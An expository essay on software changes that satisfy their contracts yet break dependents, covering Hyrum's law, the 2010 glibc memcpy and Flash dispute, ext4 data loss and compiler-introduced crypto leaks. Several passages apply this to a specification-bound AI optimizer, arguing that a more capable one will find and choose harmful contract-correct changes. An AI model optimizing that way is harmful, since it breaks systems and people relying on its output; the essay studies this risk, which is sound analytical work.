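# Contract-correct software changes that harm downstream users, as a model of bounded optimization

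## Contracts, dependents and the optimizer checked only against a contract

In software engineering, a contract specifies what a piece of code must do for the programs that use it, and what those programs must do in return. Programmers regularly rewrite the code behind a contract to make it faster, smaller or easier to read. Quite often, the new version noticeably affects the programs that use it despite meeting the contract, which is supposed to make such changes safe. For example, a program may crash after someone replaces a library it uses, even though the new library does everything in its documentation.

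Programmers have long dealt with this, and it also interests people who work on AI safety. An AI system that may only improve a piece of code, and whose every change must pass a check against a written specification, looks about as confined as an optimizer can be. Human programmers and ordinary compilers have worked under much the same arrangement for years, so their record can help show whether the system's effects are confined too.

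### What a contract fixes and what it leaves open

The term "contract" comes from commerce, and Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, explains it with a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a parcel of at most 5 kg, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it to the recipient within four hours. Each party's duty benefits the other. The courier never has to handle an oversized or overweight parcel, and the client need not care how the courier crosses the city. In software, the client is the calling program and the supplier is the code it calls. The precondition is what the client must ensure before the call, and the postcondition is what the supplier guarantees afterwards. Meyer treats a broken precondition as a bug in the client and a broken postcondition as a bug in the supplier.

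Google's handbook *Software Engineering at Google* has a Python example of a function that returns a set of five fruits, which happens to print durian, carrot, apple, eggplant, banana. A set has no order, so the contract covers only which fruits come back. The function would satisfy the contract if it returned them in any of the 120 possible orders, or reshuffled them on every call. The order is unspecified behaviour, which means that a user can observe it but the contract does not fix it. Running time, memory use and the wording of error messages are usually unspecified too.

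Meyer and Weber (2025) formalize this in *Programming Really Is Simple Mathematics*. A specification consists of a set of acceptable starting states (the precondition) and a relation that links each starting state to its acceptable results (the postcondition). Because the postcondition is a relation and not a function, one input may have several acceptable results. In their running example, the square root, the result squared must approximately equal the input, so both 2 and −2 are acceptable for the input 4. One program *refines* another if it accepts at least the other's inputs and, on those inputs, produces only results that the other allows. It *implements* the other if it also has some result for every input it accepts. Calling a program "correct" then means only that it implements its specification.

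An optimizer, in this setting, is a rule for choosing among implementations. Call the contract S, and let I(S) be the set of all implementations that satisfy it. A contract-bounded optimizer, which may be a person, a compiler or an AI system, measures some cost such as running time or code length and picks

f₁ = the member of I(S) with the lowest cost.

The old implementation, f₀, was also in I(S), so replacing it with f₁ is a contract-correct change. Let D be a dependent, meaning a program, organisation or person that relies on the software. The change harms D when D worked with f₀ but fails with f₁.

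A dependent that works with every member of I(S) cannot be harmed this way. But D has run against f₀, not S, and although f₀ and f₁ both refine S, f₁ need not refine f₀. If f₀ gives exactly one result for each input, requiring f₁ to refine it would force f₁ to give the same results, removing the freedom that the contract was meant to give the implementer. This requirement would also miss some harms, because Meyer and Weber's definition covers programs that turn an input into an output and does not include running time unless someone writes it into the state.

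### Two ways for a dependent to break

Suppose the Paris courier promises delivery within four hours but has always taken one. A restaurant starts sending hot meals, relying on a speed the courier never promised. Then the courier replaces its motorbikes with a shared van that takes three and a half hours, and the meals arrive cold.

The same thing happens with sets and tables in software. The documentation for Java's HashMap, a standard lookup table, does not guarantee the order in which entries come out, or that the order will stay the same over time. In practice it stayed the same for years. *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law*, by eaftan, reports that when a new version of Java changed the order, Google's Java engineers found tests that asserted a particular order and tests that passed only because another test had always run first and done some setup. Hardly anyone had meant to depend on the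 order, but their tests had passed and they had moved on to other work.

Another client of the courier has been sending 6 kg parcels all along, because the riders never weighed anything, but the van has a scale. Here D had been breaking a precondition without consequence. The best-known example in programming is what the C standard calls undefined behaviour. *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, a draft by Svoboda from a study group of the C committee, explicitly treats it as a contract between the standard, the programmer and the compiler. For certain erroneous operations, the standard "imposes no requirements". If an array has five slots, numbered 0 to 4, a programmer who writes to slot x implicitly promises that x is in that range. C does not require a check, because checking every access would take time.

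The compiler may go further and reason from the promise. If the program writes to slot x and afterwards tests whether x is greater than 5, a compiler may delete the test together with the code it guards, provided that code has no observable effect, because in a program that keeps its promises the answer is always no. Programmers who try to catch integer overflow by asking whether x + 1 is greater than x lose their safeguard in the same way: for ordinary signed integers, overflow is itself undefined, so the compiler may take the answer to be always yes. Svoboda notes that such bugs often stay hidden at the low optimization settings that people use during development, and so get past their tests. (C also has a category called "unspecified behavior", narrower than the general sense of the term, for cases where the standard offers two or more options and the compiler may take any of them. A program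 that counts on one of the options is like the restaurant.)

Under Meyer's rule, the sender of heavy parcels is clearly at fault. The restaurant is a harder case because neither side broke a clause. In *Breaking and Mending Compatibility*, Feathers argues that suppliers should be free to change anything outside the contract, though he concedes that users can force unwanted compatibility on a supplier just by complaining. eaftan says an engineer can't simply break dependents, at least when upgrading a whole company's shared code, where thousands of places may rely on the old order. Meyer himself counts general law and common business practice as part of every contract, written down or not, so a client who has had one-hour delivery for ten years might well appeal to custom.

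Some dependents also have little choice but to rely on behavior that the contract doesn't guarantee. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) considers a small C list library with separate functions to create, add to, remove from, measure and free a list. Even if each function provably meets its own contract, the library may still fail its intended purpose, because the guarantees of one call may be too weak to establish the precondition of the next. A client who wants to use the library must then rely on what the current implementation happens to do.

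None of this enters the condition for harm, which leaves blame out. The meal is cold whoever should have known better.

### Hyrum's law

The best-known answer to how often dependents rely on things outside the contract is a rule of thumb called Hyrum's law. Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google, spent years changing low-level infrastructure and the company's core C++ libraries, and found that even the simplest library change made some distant system fail. His colleague Titus Winters named the observation after him. According to the law, once an API (application programming interface, the calls through which one program uses another) has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody," whatever the contract promises. Google's handbook compares the law to entropy, which engineers can plan for and slow down but not eliminate.

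The law is imprecise, since it does not specify how many users are enough, and it comes from an unusual setting, a company with tens of thousands of engineers. But simple arithmetic makes it plausible. Suppose a change has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking any given dependent, and there are 10,000 dependents that break independently of each other. The chance that none of them breaks is about 1 in 22,000. Users can come to depend even on behavior that was made unpredictable on purpose. Some languages now shuffle the order of their hash tables so that nobody can rely on it, and Google's handbook mentions code that used the shuffled order as a slow source of random numbers. Restoring a fixed order would break that code.

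### Four kinds of change

Refactoring is the mildest case. Fowler (2004), in *Definition Of Refactoring*, defines it as a change to a program's internal structure that makes it easier to understand and cheaper to modify without changing its observable behaviour. This leaves open which observers count. The Code Whisperer's *What is refactoring* (2022) distinguishes between one particular observer, all possible observers and reasonable observers, and points out that refactoring is strictly speaking impossible if all possible observers count. It suggests preserving enough behaviour to satisfy the project's community. That is a sensible rule for a team, but it does little for dependents outside the community, whom the person making the change has usually never heard of. Economists would call a cost that lands on them an externality.

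Performance changes replace one algorithm or data structure with another, and pressure for them builds even when the existing code is correct. The Google handbook notes that linked lists and binary search trees from the company's early days still give right answers but make poor use of modern processors, whose speed has increasingly outpaced that of memory. *Performance Tip of the Week #93* (Kennelly, 2025) describes GoodFastHash, a fast Google hash function that turns a piece of data into a number for quick lookup. A comment in the code warned that the algorithm would change from time to time. Other code came to depend on the existing algorithm anyway. Some of that code was only brittle tests, but some production systems had used the numbers as permanent labels for stored data, and the dependence delayed improvements to the function.

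A timing shift can change when results arrive without changing the results themselves. If the code gets slower, a caller may miss a deadline. If it gets faster, two parts of a program that had always happened to finish in the right order may stop doing so. If the running time depends on a secret, such as a cryptographic key, an outsider who measures it can learn about the secret. Most software contracts, unlike Meyer's courier contract, set no time limit.

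Changes to the text of an error message look the most trivial. In the Go programming language, a web server can cap the size of incoming requests, and for years programs could recognise the resulting error only by comparing its English wording. sslavic (2019), in *net/http*, asked for a distinct error type that programs could test for instead. The maintainers accepted the proposal in December 2021, but the old wording stayed. A comment beside it in Go's source code now reads, "Due to Hyrum's law, this text cannot be changed" (huizhou92, *Software Engineering*).

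### Indifference and using up

An optimizer confined to I(S) can harm dependents for two reasons, and which one applies affects what happens as optimizers get better. Its objective may not depend on a property that D needs, so the optimizer changes that property as a side effect, or removing the property may improve its score on the objective.

The two come apart if one asks what it would cost to spare D. Let K be the set of implementations with which D still works. Then the price of sparing D is

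Δ = (lowest cost among members of I(S) that are also in K) − (lowest cost in I(S)).

Δ is never negative, and it is never larger than the whole gain from replacing f₀ with the version the optimizer ranks best, because f₀ always spares D. When Δ is zero, the optimizer does equally well whether or not it harms D. For example, someone who rewords an error message while tidying a file gains nothing from the new wording. When Δ is positive, part of the gain requires harming D. The production systems that used GoodFastHash's numbers as labels needed exactly those numbers, so nearly any better hash function would have broken them. Similarly, when a C compiler deletes a check that the programmer added as a safeguard, it saves the time the check took to run.

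Kennelly, writing for performance engineers, describes changes to observable but unspecified behaviour as a large source of performance gains. This is testimony from one company, with no figure for the share, but it suggests that such changes are fairly ordinary in performance work. Google also accepts some slower operations to keep itself free to make them. Its current hash table, SwissMap, varies its iteration order from one table to the next so that no one can depend on it. Copying a table of simple values therefore requires recomputing the hash of every key, when a plain memory copy would otherwise do.

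If the optimizer is indifferent, it is enough to break ties in favour of the version that behaves most like the old one. Impact measures in AI safety research, which penalise an agent for changing the world more than it needs to, rest on a similar idea. Without the tie-break, D survives only by luck, but a more capable optimizer is no more likely to break D on any given change than a less capable one. When Δ is positive, no tie-break helps. A mediocre optimizer may never find the version that drops what D needs, but a thorough one will find it and choose it, however small the gain. A theorem on incomplete objectives gives a similar result for AI agents under certain conditions.

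This matters for the confined AI system. Language models already help to write contracts and to prove that code meets them, and a machine-checked proof is better evidence than any human review that f₁ belongs to I(S). But the proof contains no information about K, and the optimizer has only S and the old code to work from. D's own programmers often could not describe K either, because they never chose to rely on the order or the timing.

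## Two Linux disputes: memcpy in 2010 and ext4 in 2009

In 2010 a faster way of copying memory garbled the sound in many Linux users' web browsers. A year earlier, a new file system had started leaving some users with empty files after a crash. Both changes kept to the contract, and Linux developers argued about them in public, so their reasons are on record, along with a few measurements.

### Copying five letters one place left

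Nearly every program on a typical Linux machine gets its basic functions from the GNU C library (glibc). One of these, memcpy, copies a given number of bytes from one area of memory to another. The caller must make sure that the two areas do not overlap. Linux man-pages' *memcpy(3)* directs callers with overlapping areas to another function, memmove, which handles them correctly. If a caller gives memcpy overlapping areas anyway, the behaviour is undefined, and the caller is in the same position as the client with the 6 kg parcels.

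What actually happens depends on the order in which memcpy copies the bytes. Suppose memory holds the letters abcdef, and a program copies the last five of them one place to the left. Memory then changes like this:

| Bytes copied | Forwards | Backwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | abcdef | abcdef |
| 1 | bbcdef | abcdff |
| 2 | bccdef | abcfff |
| 3 | bcddef | abffff |
| 4 | bcdeef | afffff |
| 5 | bcdeff | ffffff |

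A forward copy moves each letter of bcdef before another one overwrites it. The first five places end up holding bcdef, as intended, and the sixth keeps its old f. A backward copy overwrites the e in its first step, before the next step can move it, and the f spreads through the whole string.

If the data is moving right instead, copying backwards is safe and copying forwards garbles it. Since memcpy had traditionally copied forwards, a programmer who wrongly used it to shift data right would probably notice soon, while one who used it to shift data left could go for years without seeing anything wrong.

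### The strange sound on Fedora 14

H.J. Lu, who worked at Intel, gave glibc new copying routines for three families of Intel processor in *Improve 64bit memcpy/memmove for Atom, Core 2 and Core i7* (Lu, 2010). The routines sometimes copied backwards. Andreas Schwab, who maintained glibc for the Linux distribution Fedora, asked whether Lu had run the test suite, and Lu answered "Yes." But there is no reason for a test of the contract to call memcpy with overlapping areas, because no result would count as wrong.

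That September, JCHuynh (2010) reported in *Strange sound on mp3 flash website* that music sites sounded terrible on the upcoming Fedora 14. The sites used Flash, the Adobe plugin that then played much of the web's audio and video. The same version of Flash had worked on Fedora 13. People in the thread first suspected the sound driver and the kernel. Michael Young then tested different glibc versions and traced the fault to one update. Sitsofe Wheeler ran Flash under Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors. Valgrind substitutes its own memcpy, which tolerates overlap, so the distortion went away, but it also printed a warning about the call responsible.

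Flash had called memcpy to copy 1,280 bytes to an address 1,024 bytes lower, so the source and destination overlapped by 256 bytes. A backward copy overwrites those 256 bytes before reading them, so the first 256 bytes of the result, a fifth of the block, wrongly duplicate the last 256.

Other software had made the same mistake. One user in JCHuynh's thread traced distorted sound to an MP3 plugin from 2007 that had never given trouble before. When Felipe Contreras, a developer, made his copy of glibc crash on any overlap, Fedora's own sound server crashed. Even the Linux kernel had a memmove that called the kernel's memcpy and relied on it to go forwards, an assumption that Ma, at Intel, sent in a patch to remove. Red Hat's *Source and destination overlap in memcpy* describes a customer's program that crashed now and then after a system upgrade. Valgrind found it copying 15 bytes one place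 left, much as in the table. (Very short copies were probably safe even in the new code, so this one may not have caused the crashes.)

Not all of these callers had been careless. A participant in the later glibc discussion pointed to squashfs, a compressed file system whose tools had used memcpy on data that did not overlap until a later code change made it overlap.

### How much faster it was

Several people in the thread asked why anyone would copy backwards. Ma (2010) proposed the same technique for the kernel in *Optimize memcpy by avoiding memory false dependece* and gave the reason. A modern processor starts later reads before earlier writes have finished, unless they touch the same address. The Intel chips of the time compared only the last digits of the two addresses, which is quick but sometimes mistakes different addresses for the same one.

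Suppose the source address ends in 004 and the destination address in 008 (in hexadecimal), in different parts of memory. A forward copy writes eight bytes at 008 and then reads the next eight at 00c. Based on their last digits alone, the two ranges appear to overlap, so the processor waits unnecessarily for the write to finish. A backward copy avoids this wait because it writes at 010 first and then reads at 004, and those ranges do not appear to overlap. The new glibc code chose the copy direction based on the distance between source and destination.

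Ma wrote in the Fedora thread that this reordering alone made copying 1.83 times as fast on a Core 2 processor. On a Core i7, the new code was up to twice as fast for copies of up to 127 bytes and up to 1.5 times as fast for 1,024 bytes.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and had been hearing the bad sound himself, got a different result. He wrote a memcpy of a few lines that always copied forwards, and timed it against glibc's on 1,280-byte copies like the one in Flash. His version was consistently a little faster when the data was already in the processor's cache. When it wasn't, his version was faster in six runs out of ten, which he put down to noise. He concluded that glibc's change had a known harm but no known benefit.

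Both sets of numbers are probably right, because the speed-up depended on how the data was aligned in memory. In Ma's figures for the kernel, the gain at 1,024 bytes is 1.5-fold when source and destination are aligned differently, and zero when both start on an even boundary. Torvalds had tested only well-aligned copies, on a processor he did not name.

Most important for the dispute, Lu reported the same speedups for memcpy and for memmove, which has to handle overlap. With the patch, both were up to three times as fast on the Atom and up to four times as fast on the Core 2. Contreras pointed out in the thread that whether to copy backwards and whether to check for overlap are separate questions, and that Intel's measurements were about the first.

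### The case for the maintainers

Fedora closed JCHuynh's report as "not a bug." Schwab argued that callers had broken a rule as old as the function, and he told people to take it up with Adobe. Jakub Jelinek, another glibc developer, cited half a dozen standards that forbid overlap. He wrote that backward compatibility covers only correctly written programs.

Ulrich Drepper, who led glibc, was less concerned with the rule than with future versions of memcpy. Replying to Torvalds, he granted that the new memcpy might be only slightly faster than one that tolerated overlap, but said this was not very important. He argued that there would be other implementations in future, and that buggy programs should not stop glibc from using them.

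A participant who signed as Uno asked which accidental behavior of the old memcpy glibc was supposed to preserve. Because the old code copied forward, a programmer could write "abc" at the start of a buffer, then copy the buffer onto itself three bytes to the right. memcpy would read bytes it had already written and fill the buffer with "abcabcabc". Making memcpy tolerate overlap would fix Flash but break this trick, because memmove would copy the original contents. Nobody in the thread produced a program that used the trick, but the objection holds in principle. The old code had more than one quirk that callers could exploit, and "do the right thing" covers only the callers who wanted an ordinary copy.

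In *Fixing the glibc adobe flash incompatibility*, jwrdegoede asked Fedora's steering committee to step in, while agreeing that the glibc developers were technically completely correct. One reply objected that a workaround would remove Adobe's incentive to fix its code. The committee asked the maintainers to reconsider but declined to force them. In 2017, a new commenter in the Fedora thread argued that if misusing memcpy has no consequences, more and more code will do it, and the eventual break will be worse.

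### The case for Torvalds

Torvalds never claimed that Flash was correct. His report to the glibc project, *memcpy acts randomly (and differently) with overlapping areas* (Torvalds, 2011), opens by conceding that the behaviour is technically undefined. He had made the same mistake in Git, the version control system he wrote. He objected that working programs had stopped working and that the people affected could do nothing about it. The kernel's developers do not allow themselves to break working programs without a major reason. An ordinary user with bad sound doesn't care whose fault it is and will decide that Fedora is broken.

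Events supported his point about the users. They couldn't repair Flash properly because Adobe did not publish its source code. Those who knew how could preload a substitute memcpy. Paulius Zaleckas fixed the plugin by changing one byte in the file so that it called memmove instead of memcpy, but Adobe's licence prohibited distributing patched copies. Adobe told a user in November 2010 that it was testing a fix, but the public did not get a fixed plugin until the Flash 11 beta, around July 2011.

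He also thought that testing could not catch the problem. The new glibc chose among several versions of memcpy according to the processor, so a developer and a user might run different code under the same name. One Fedora user found that sound worked fine on a netbook with an Atom processor but was intolerable on a Pentium laptop. A developer who owned only the netbook could follow Drepper's advice to test before release and still miss the problem.

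To tolerate overlap, memcpy has to compare two addresses and choose a copying direction, which Torvalds estimated would take a couple of processor cycles. Someone on the steering committee's ticket objected that, for a very short copy, checking might take longer than copying. Torvalds's draft patch avoided this problem by handling short copies first. Below 80 bytes, the new routines read all the data before writing any of it, so they handle overlap correctly without a check. Above 80 bytes, two or three extra cycles are a negligible part of the total.

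He had not tested the patch (he couldn't get glibc to build), so the figure is an expert's estimate. The safe version he wanted more or less existed already. Lu's code for memcpy and memmove came from the same source file, which the build process compiled once with the overlap check and once without. Torvalds suspected that keeping two copies of the same routine in memory slowed the system more than the check did. If so, the loss from sparing Flash (Δ in the previous section) was zero for the system as a whole, and looked positive only when counting the instructions inside one function.

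### Symbol versioning

The solution was a feature that glibc had used for years to change functions without breaking old programs. Matthew Garrett, a Linux developer, had suggested it in the Fedora thread in November 2010. Each function in the library has a version label. When a developer builds a program, the linker records the current label, and when a user starts the program, the system looks for the function with that label. The library can therefore contain two functions with the same name, and each program uses the one it was built with.

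Drepper proposed this within hours of Torvalds's report, and Jelinek simplified it. Programs built before glibc 2.14 had recorded the label GLIBC_2.2.5 for memcpy, so glibc would run memmove when they called it. Programs built from 2.14 onwards would record GLIBC_2.14 and get the fast version, for which the result of an overlapping copy remained undefined. Lu wrote the patch, and Drepper announced on 1 April 2011 that it was in glibc.

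Old binaries were now safer than they had been with the traditional memcpy, because memmove handles overlap in both directions and the traditional memcpy had handled it in only one. Flash worked again without any change by Adobe. Relinked programs were not protected. If a developer rebuilt faulty code without changing it, the rebuilt program would pick up the new label and the fault could reappear. Michael Cronenworth, who had found an overlapping copy in commercial software used by his employer, asked in July 2011 why Fedora 15 still copied backwards for him. Garrett confirmed that this was the intended behavior for anything built against the new library.

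Contreras had raised this before the merge. Drepper answered that anyone who relinks without retesting is irresponsible, and Contreras replied that nobody can test every path through a program. Torvalds accepted that the plan dealt with the immediate breakage but could not see why new programs should be exposed to the hazard. Contreras also suggested a transition in which newly built programs would crash on any overlapping call for one release, so that developers would find the mistake, and the next release would drop the check. This would have used a few extra cycles for a limited time and replaced a silent fault with an obvious one. Drepper merged the original plan without the transition.

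Versioning protects everyone who depended on the old behaviour when it changed, even though the library's maintainers had no list of faulty programs. It works here because a compiled program carries a record of when it was built. It also requires the maintainers to keep the old behaviour, or something at least as forgiving, for as long as old programs remain in use.

The label also protects only against problems people have noticed. In 2013 Tudor Bosman reported to the glibc thread that backward copying had slowed down his program on newer processors. The program copied between files that the operating system had mapped into memory, and he had told the system to expect reads from start to end so that it could fetch data in advance. A memcpy that started from the end made the advance fetching ineffective. By his account his code was correct, and he had only assumed that a copy starts at the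 beginning.

### ext4 and the empty files

In the ext4 dispute, the dependent programs had broken no rule. ext4 was the successor to ext3, the file system most Linux machines used in 2009, and it introduced delayed allocation. When a program writes to a file, ext4 holds the data in memory for a while before assigning it a place on the disk. This lets ext4 write in long runs and keep each file in fewer pieces, which speeds up both writing and later reading.

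ext3 had worked differently. Every five seconds it committed its recent changes to disk, including changes to file names and sizes. By default, it wrote out the contents of the affected files before it committed the changes themselves. Theodore Ts'o, who maintained ext4, explains in *Delayed allocation and the zero-length file problem* (2009) that this order was a security measure. Without it, a crash could leave a new file pointing at disk space that still held somebody else's deleted e-mail. As a by-product, anything a program wrote was safely on disk about five seconds later. On ext4 the wait could be as long as 60 seconds.

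Many programs save a file by first writing the new version under a temporary name. Take one that keeps its settings in a file named foo:

1. It creates foo.tmp and writes the new settings to it. On ext4 the data is so far only in memory, with no place on the disk.
2. It closes foo.tmp. Closing a file does not force anything to the disk.
3. It renames foo.tmp to foo. The name foo now belongs to the new file, and the old settings no longer have a name.
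4. Within seconds, ext4 commits the new name to disk. The data may still be waiting.
5. The machine crashes. After the restart, foo exists and has a length of zero. The new settings were lost with the memory, and the old ones went with the rename.

On ext3, the data would have reached the disk before the rename did. A crash would have left either the old settings or the new ones, which is why programmers used the temporary file. On ext4, there was a gap of up to a minute in which a crash could lose both.

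Some programs used the cruder method of emptying the existing file and writing the new contents straight into it. This had always been risky, because a crash before the new contents reached the disk could leave the file empty, but on ext3 the period of risk was short.

### Ts'o and Garrett

Ts'o argued that ext4 kept to the contract. POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, had never guaranteed that written data would reach the disk within five seconds or in any particular order. A program that needs its data on disk must call fsync, which waits until the data is there. He said application writers had got lazy because ext3 was so forgiving, and that programs would have to call fsync anyway because XFS, ZFS and most other modern file systems also delayed allocation. He was also surprised by how often some Ubuntu users' machines crashed, apparently because of proprietary graphics drivers,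 and did not think a file system should have to compensate for those crashes.

However, ext3 had also given application writers a reason to avoid fsync. Under its default settings, a program that called fsync on one small file could end up waiting for all the unwritten data on the file system to reach the disk. The Firefox browser had run into this not long before. Ts'o himself described the problem as a point in ext4's favour, since ext4 did not have it. But it also means that programmers had responded sensibly to ext3, which had made the official method slow and the unofficial one safe.

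Matthew Garrett, who suggested symbol versioning for memcpy the following year, replied to Ts'o in a post excerpted in Linux Today's *ext4, application expectations and power management*. He agreed that emptying a file and then writing to it risks failure, and that no file system can determine what the program was meant to do. He disagreed about the rename. Programs that save this way can tolerate losing the latest change in a crash, but they need the file to hold either the old contents or the new, as it had under ext3.

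Garrett also objected to fsync's effect on power use. A laptop saves energy by letting its disk stop spinning between writes, and fsync forces an immediate write. If every program called it whenever it saved a preference, the disk would hardly ever stop. The programs only needed their data to reach the disk before the rename did, whenever that was, and POSIX had no call for requesting this.

alexl (2009), a developer who had to deal with the consequences, makes a similar argument in *Ts'o*, a comment thread on the news site LWN. POSIX promises that a rename happens all at once, which protects a file from other programs using it at the same moment, but the promise does not cover crashes. alexl had already changed the file-saving code in GLib, a library behind many Linux desktop programs, to call fsync before replacing a file. But alexl argues that if all applications did that, the whole system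 would be slower than if the file system wrote a file's data to disk before the rename. Requiring applications to follow the contract would therefore have cancelled some of the speed the change was supposed to bring.

When Ts'o wrote his post, he already had patches waiting for version 2.6.30 of the Linux kernel. With these patches, ext4 no longer delays allocation when a program replaces a file. If the program renames a new file over an old one, ext4 allocates disk space for the data immediately and writes the data before the next commit, as ext3 did. It does the same when a program closes a file that it had emptied and rewritten. ext4 still delays allocation for brand-new files, so a crash can leave one of those empty, but there is no older version to lose. For users whose machines crashed constantly, Ts'o recommended turning off delayed allocation. He expected this to reduce performance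 significantly but had not measured it.

### How many programs relied on it

Ts'o and Garrett were both guessing how many applications depended on what a file system happened to do in a crash. Five years later, Pillai, Chidambaram and colleagues investigated this in *All File Systems Are Not Created Equal* (2014). They built one tool to test what six popular Linux file systems actually preserve across a crash, for example whether one write always reaches the disk before the next, and found that the file systems differed widely. They used another tool, Alice, to work out which states a crash could leave on disk while an application was updating its files, then ran the application's own recovery code on each state to see whether it worked.

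They tested eleven applications this way, including databases, version control systems and virtualization software, and found 60 vulnerabilities, or places in the source code where a crash could do damage. Every application had at least one, and many of the vulnerabilities could corrupt or lose data. The total assumes a file system that preserves very little, and one that preserves more would expose fewer vulnerabilities. LMDB, a compact database, had only one, in a 106-byte update to its file header. Its developer discussed it with the researchers in an exchange published by Chu and Pillai (2014).

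A sample of eleven programs chosen by the researchers can't be used to estimate a rate for software in general. But it included databases and version control systems, whose developers worry about crashes professionally, and even these programs relied on behavior that no standard promises. This weakens Ts'o's explanation. Laziness may explain why a desktop program never calls fsync, but it doesn't explain well why database developers who call it carefully still get the order of two writes wrong on some file systems. The contract was hard to follow even for developers who were trying, partly because ordinary tests would not reveal violations.

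### The price of sparing the dependents

The memcpy speedup came from the order of copying, so adding the missing overlap check would have prevented the harm while using only a few more processor cycles. The harm in ext4 could not be completely separated from the speedup, because the same delay in writing data made the file system fast and caused the data loss. Writing data to disk within five seconds for any program that needs it gives up part of the speed gain.

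How much of an optimization has to be given up depends on which programs need protecting. To protect every program that relied on ext3's timing, ext4 would have had to drop delayed allocation. Ts'o's patches protected only programs that replace a file, so they could drop the delay for those files and keep it for everything else, a tradeoff he evidently found acceptable. This was possible because the file system could detect the pattern that led to harm. A rename over an existing file is a fairly good sign that somebody cares about the old contents. An overlapping memcpy is even easier to detect, since it takes one comparison of addresses.

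Going by Δ alone, one would expect the memcpy dispute to have ended sooner than the ext4 one. But ext4's maintainer had patches ready when the argument began, while Flash users waited about five months after the diagnosis for a fix in glibc itself, and rebuilt programs never got one. The glibc developers were protecting something that Δ leaves out, because Δ compares implementations that exist today and Drepper wanted to keep the right to use ones that nobody had written yet. It is hard to say how much that right was worth, and nobody in the threads tried to estimate it.

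## Optimizing compilers and the timing of secret-dependent code

For decades, the C standard has explicitly given compilers the kind of freedom that Drepper wanted for glibc. It describes how a program runs on an imaginary computer, the abstract machine, and lets a compiler produce any machine code that behaves as if the program had run there. Programmers call this the as-if rule. Roughly, the machine code must match the abstract machine's input and output, and its accesses to variables that the programmer has marked `volatile`. One consequence, according to a University of Cambridge lecture on C, is that the compiler can skip part of an expression if nothing uses its value and it has no side effect that the program needs.

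The language standard defines the set of acceptable implementations, I(S), without restricting running time or what a program leaves behind in memory. The compiler searches this set for fast or compact implementations, with no information about what else the programmer might have wanted, which makes it about as pure a contract-bounded optimizer as one can find. This suits most programmers, but not cryptographers, who have to care about both running time and leftover data in memory.

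### A key that stays in memory

D'Silva, Payer and Song, in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (2015), begin with a function much like this one:

```c
void crypt(void) {
    int key = read_key();
    /* ... work with the key ... */
    key = 0;                /* erase it */
}
```

Nothing reads `key` after the last line, and on the abstract machine a function's local variables cease to exist when it returns, so the final write makes no difference there. Compiler writers call such a write a dead store, and GCC, a widely used C compiler, removes dead stores by default whenever optimization is on. On a real machine, the key then stays in memory until something overwrites it, and a flaw elsewhere in the program may expose it. Here Δ, what the compiler would give up to spare the dependent, is the time taken by one write.

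Other standard optimizations have similar effects. A compiler may merge a small function into its caller to avoid the overhead of a call, which keeps the small function's secrets in memory until the caller finishes. It may also load a secret before the privilege check that guards it, if it predicts that the check will usually succeed.

Programmers have tried to stop compilers from removing the erasure. *What you get is what you C* (Simon, Chisnall and Anderson, 2018) describes the functions that cryptographic libraries use to disguise it so that the compiler won't recognize a dead store. The 2011 C standard added `memset_s`, which compilers may not remove, but few compilers supported it. Even a successful erasure can miss copies. When a compiler runs short of registers, it saves values in temporary memory slots that the programmer cannot erase because they have no name in the source code.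 Simon and colleagues tracked secret data through the widely used packages OpenSSL, mbedTLS and GnuPG, and found a lot of it still in memory afterwards, mostly in 64-bit pieces.

The argument over blame resembles the one about memcpy. *Silent Bugs Matter* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) says that compiler developers expect users to follow the language specification and understand all its assumptions, while users may wrongly assume that their code is secure. Unlike Adobe, which had broken memcpy's precondition, the programmer who wrote `crypt` has broken no rule. D'Silva and colleagues don't call the compilers buggy either, since nobody designed them to preserve erasures.

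Compilers are still getting better at finding dead stores. Clang, the other leading open-source C compiler, is built on the LLVM toolkit. LLVM's *Clang Release Notes* for version 23.1.0 (2026) list as a potentially breaking change that Clang now removes writes to dead C++ objects more aggressively. An option turns this off, but a programmer whose class wipes its own key on destruction has to know the option exists.

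### A branch that nobody wrote

Cryptographers write constant-time code so that outsiders cannot learn a key by timing the program that uses it. The code's running time may vary, but not with the secret. In practice, the code avoids branches that depend on a secret, because a processor predicts which way each branch will go and loses time when the prediction is wrong. It also avoids memory addresses that depend on a secret, because some parts of memory are faster to access than others.

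Kyber, since standardized as ML-KEM, is an encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. At one point its reference code has to turn each bit of a secret message into either 0 or 1665, and it did so without a branch:

```c
mask  = -(int16_t)((msg[i] >> j) & 1);
value = mask & 1665;
```

The first line picks out one bit and negates it, which gives 0 or −1. In binary, −1 is all ones, so the second line gives 0 in the first case and 1665 in the second. The processor executes the same instructions either way. But some versions of Clang recognized that the code was testing a bit, and produced the equivalent of this:

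```c
value = 0;
if ((msg[i] >> j) & 1)
    value = 1665;
```

*Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation* (Purnal, 2024) reported the problem for Clang 15 to 18. It appeared at the lowest optimization level and when optimizing for size. At the two higher levels, Clang produced both the branching code and a version that handles many bits at once, and programs seemed to run the second. The leak was small, but a demonstration on Purnal's laptop used it to recover a secret key in under ten minutes. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-37880*, an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, lists the severity as high (7.5 out of 10). The Kyber team had released a corrected version by the time of the announcement.

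### More capable compilers, more leaks

Simon and colleagues had measured the general problem several years earlier. They wrote four branch-free versions of a function that chooses between two values according to a secret bit, and compiled them for older 32-bit Intel processors with three versions of Clang. They tried each function as part of a library and merged into its caller, at three optimization levels, which makes 24 optimized builds per compiler. They also repeated the test with the secret bit declared as an integer instead of a true-or-false value, since cryptographers recommend this as a way to hide its nature. Counting the builds that contained a branch in their results gives:

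| Type of the secret bit | Clang 3.0 | Clang 3.3 | Clang 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 7 of 24 | 14 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| Integer | 2 of 24 | 6 of 24 | 6 of 24 |

With optimization off, none of the builds contained a branch. Simon and colleagues attribute the rise after 3.0 to compilers getting better at spotting the tricks. Two of the four functions did the same calculation, one as a single function and the other split into smaller functions. Only the split version stayed branch-free in every build.

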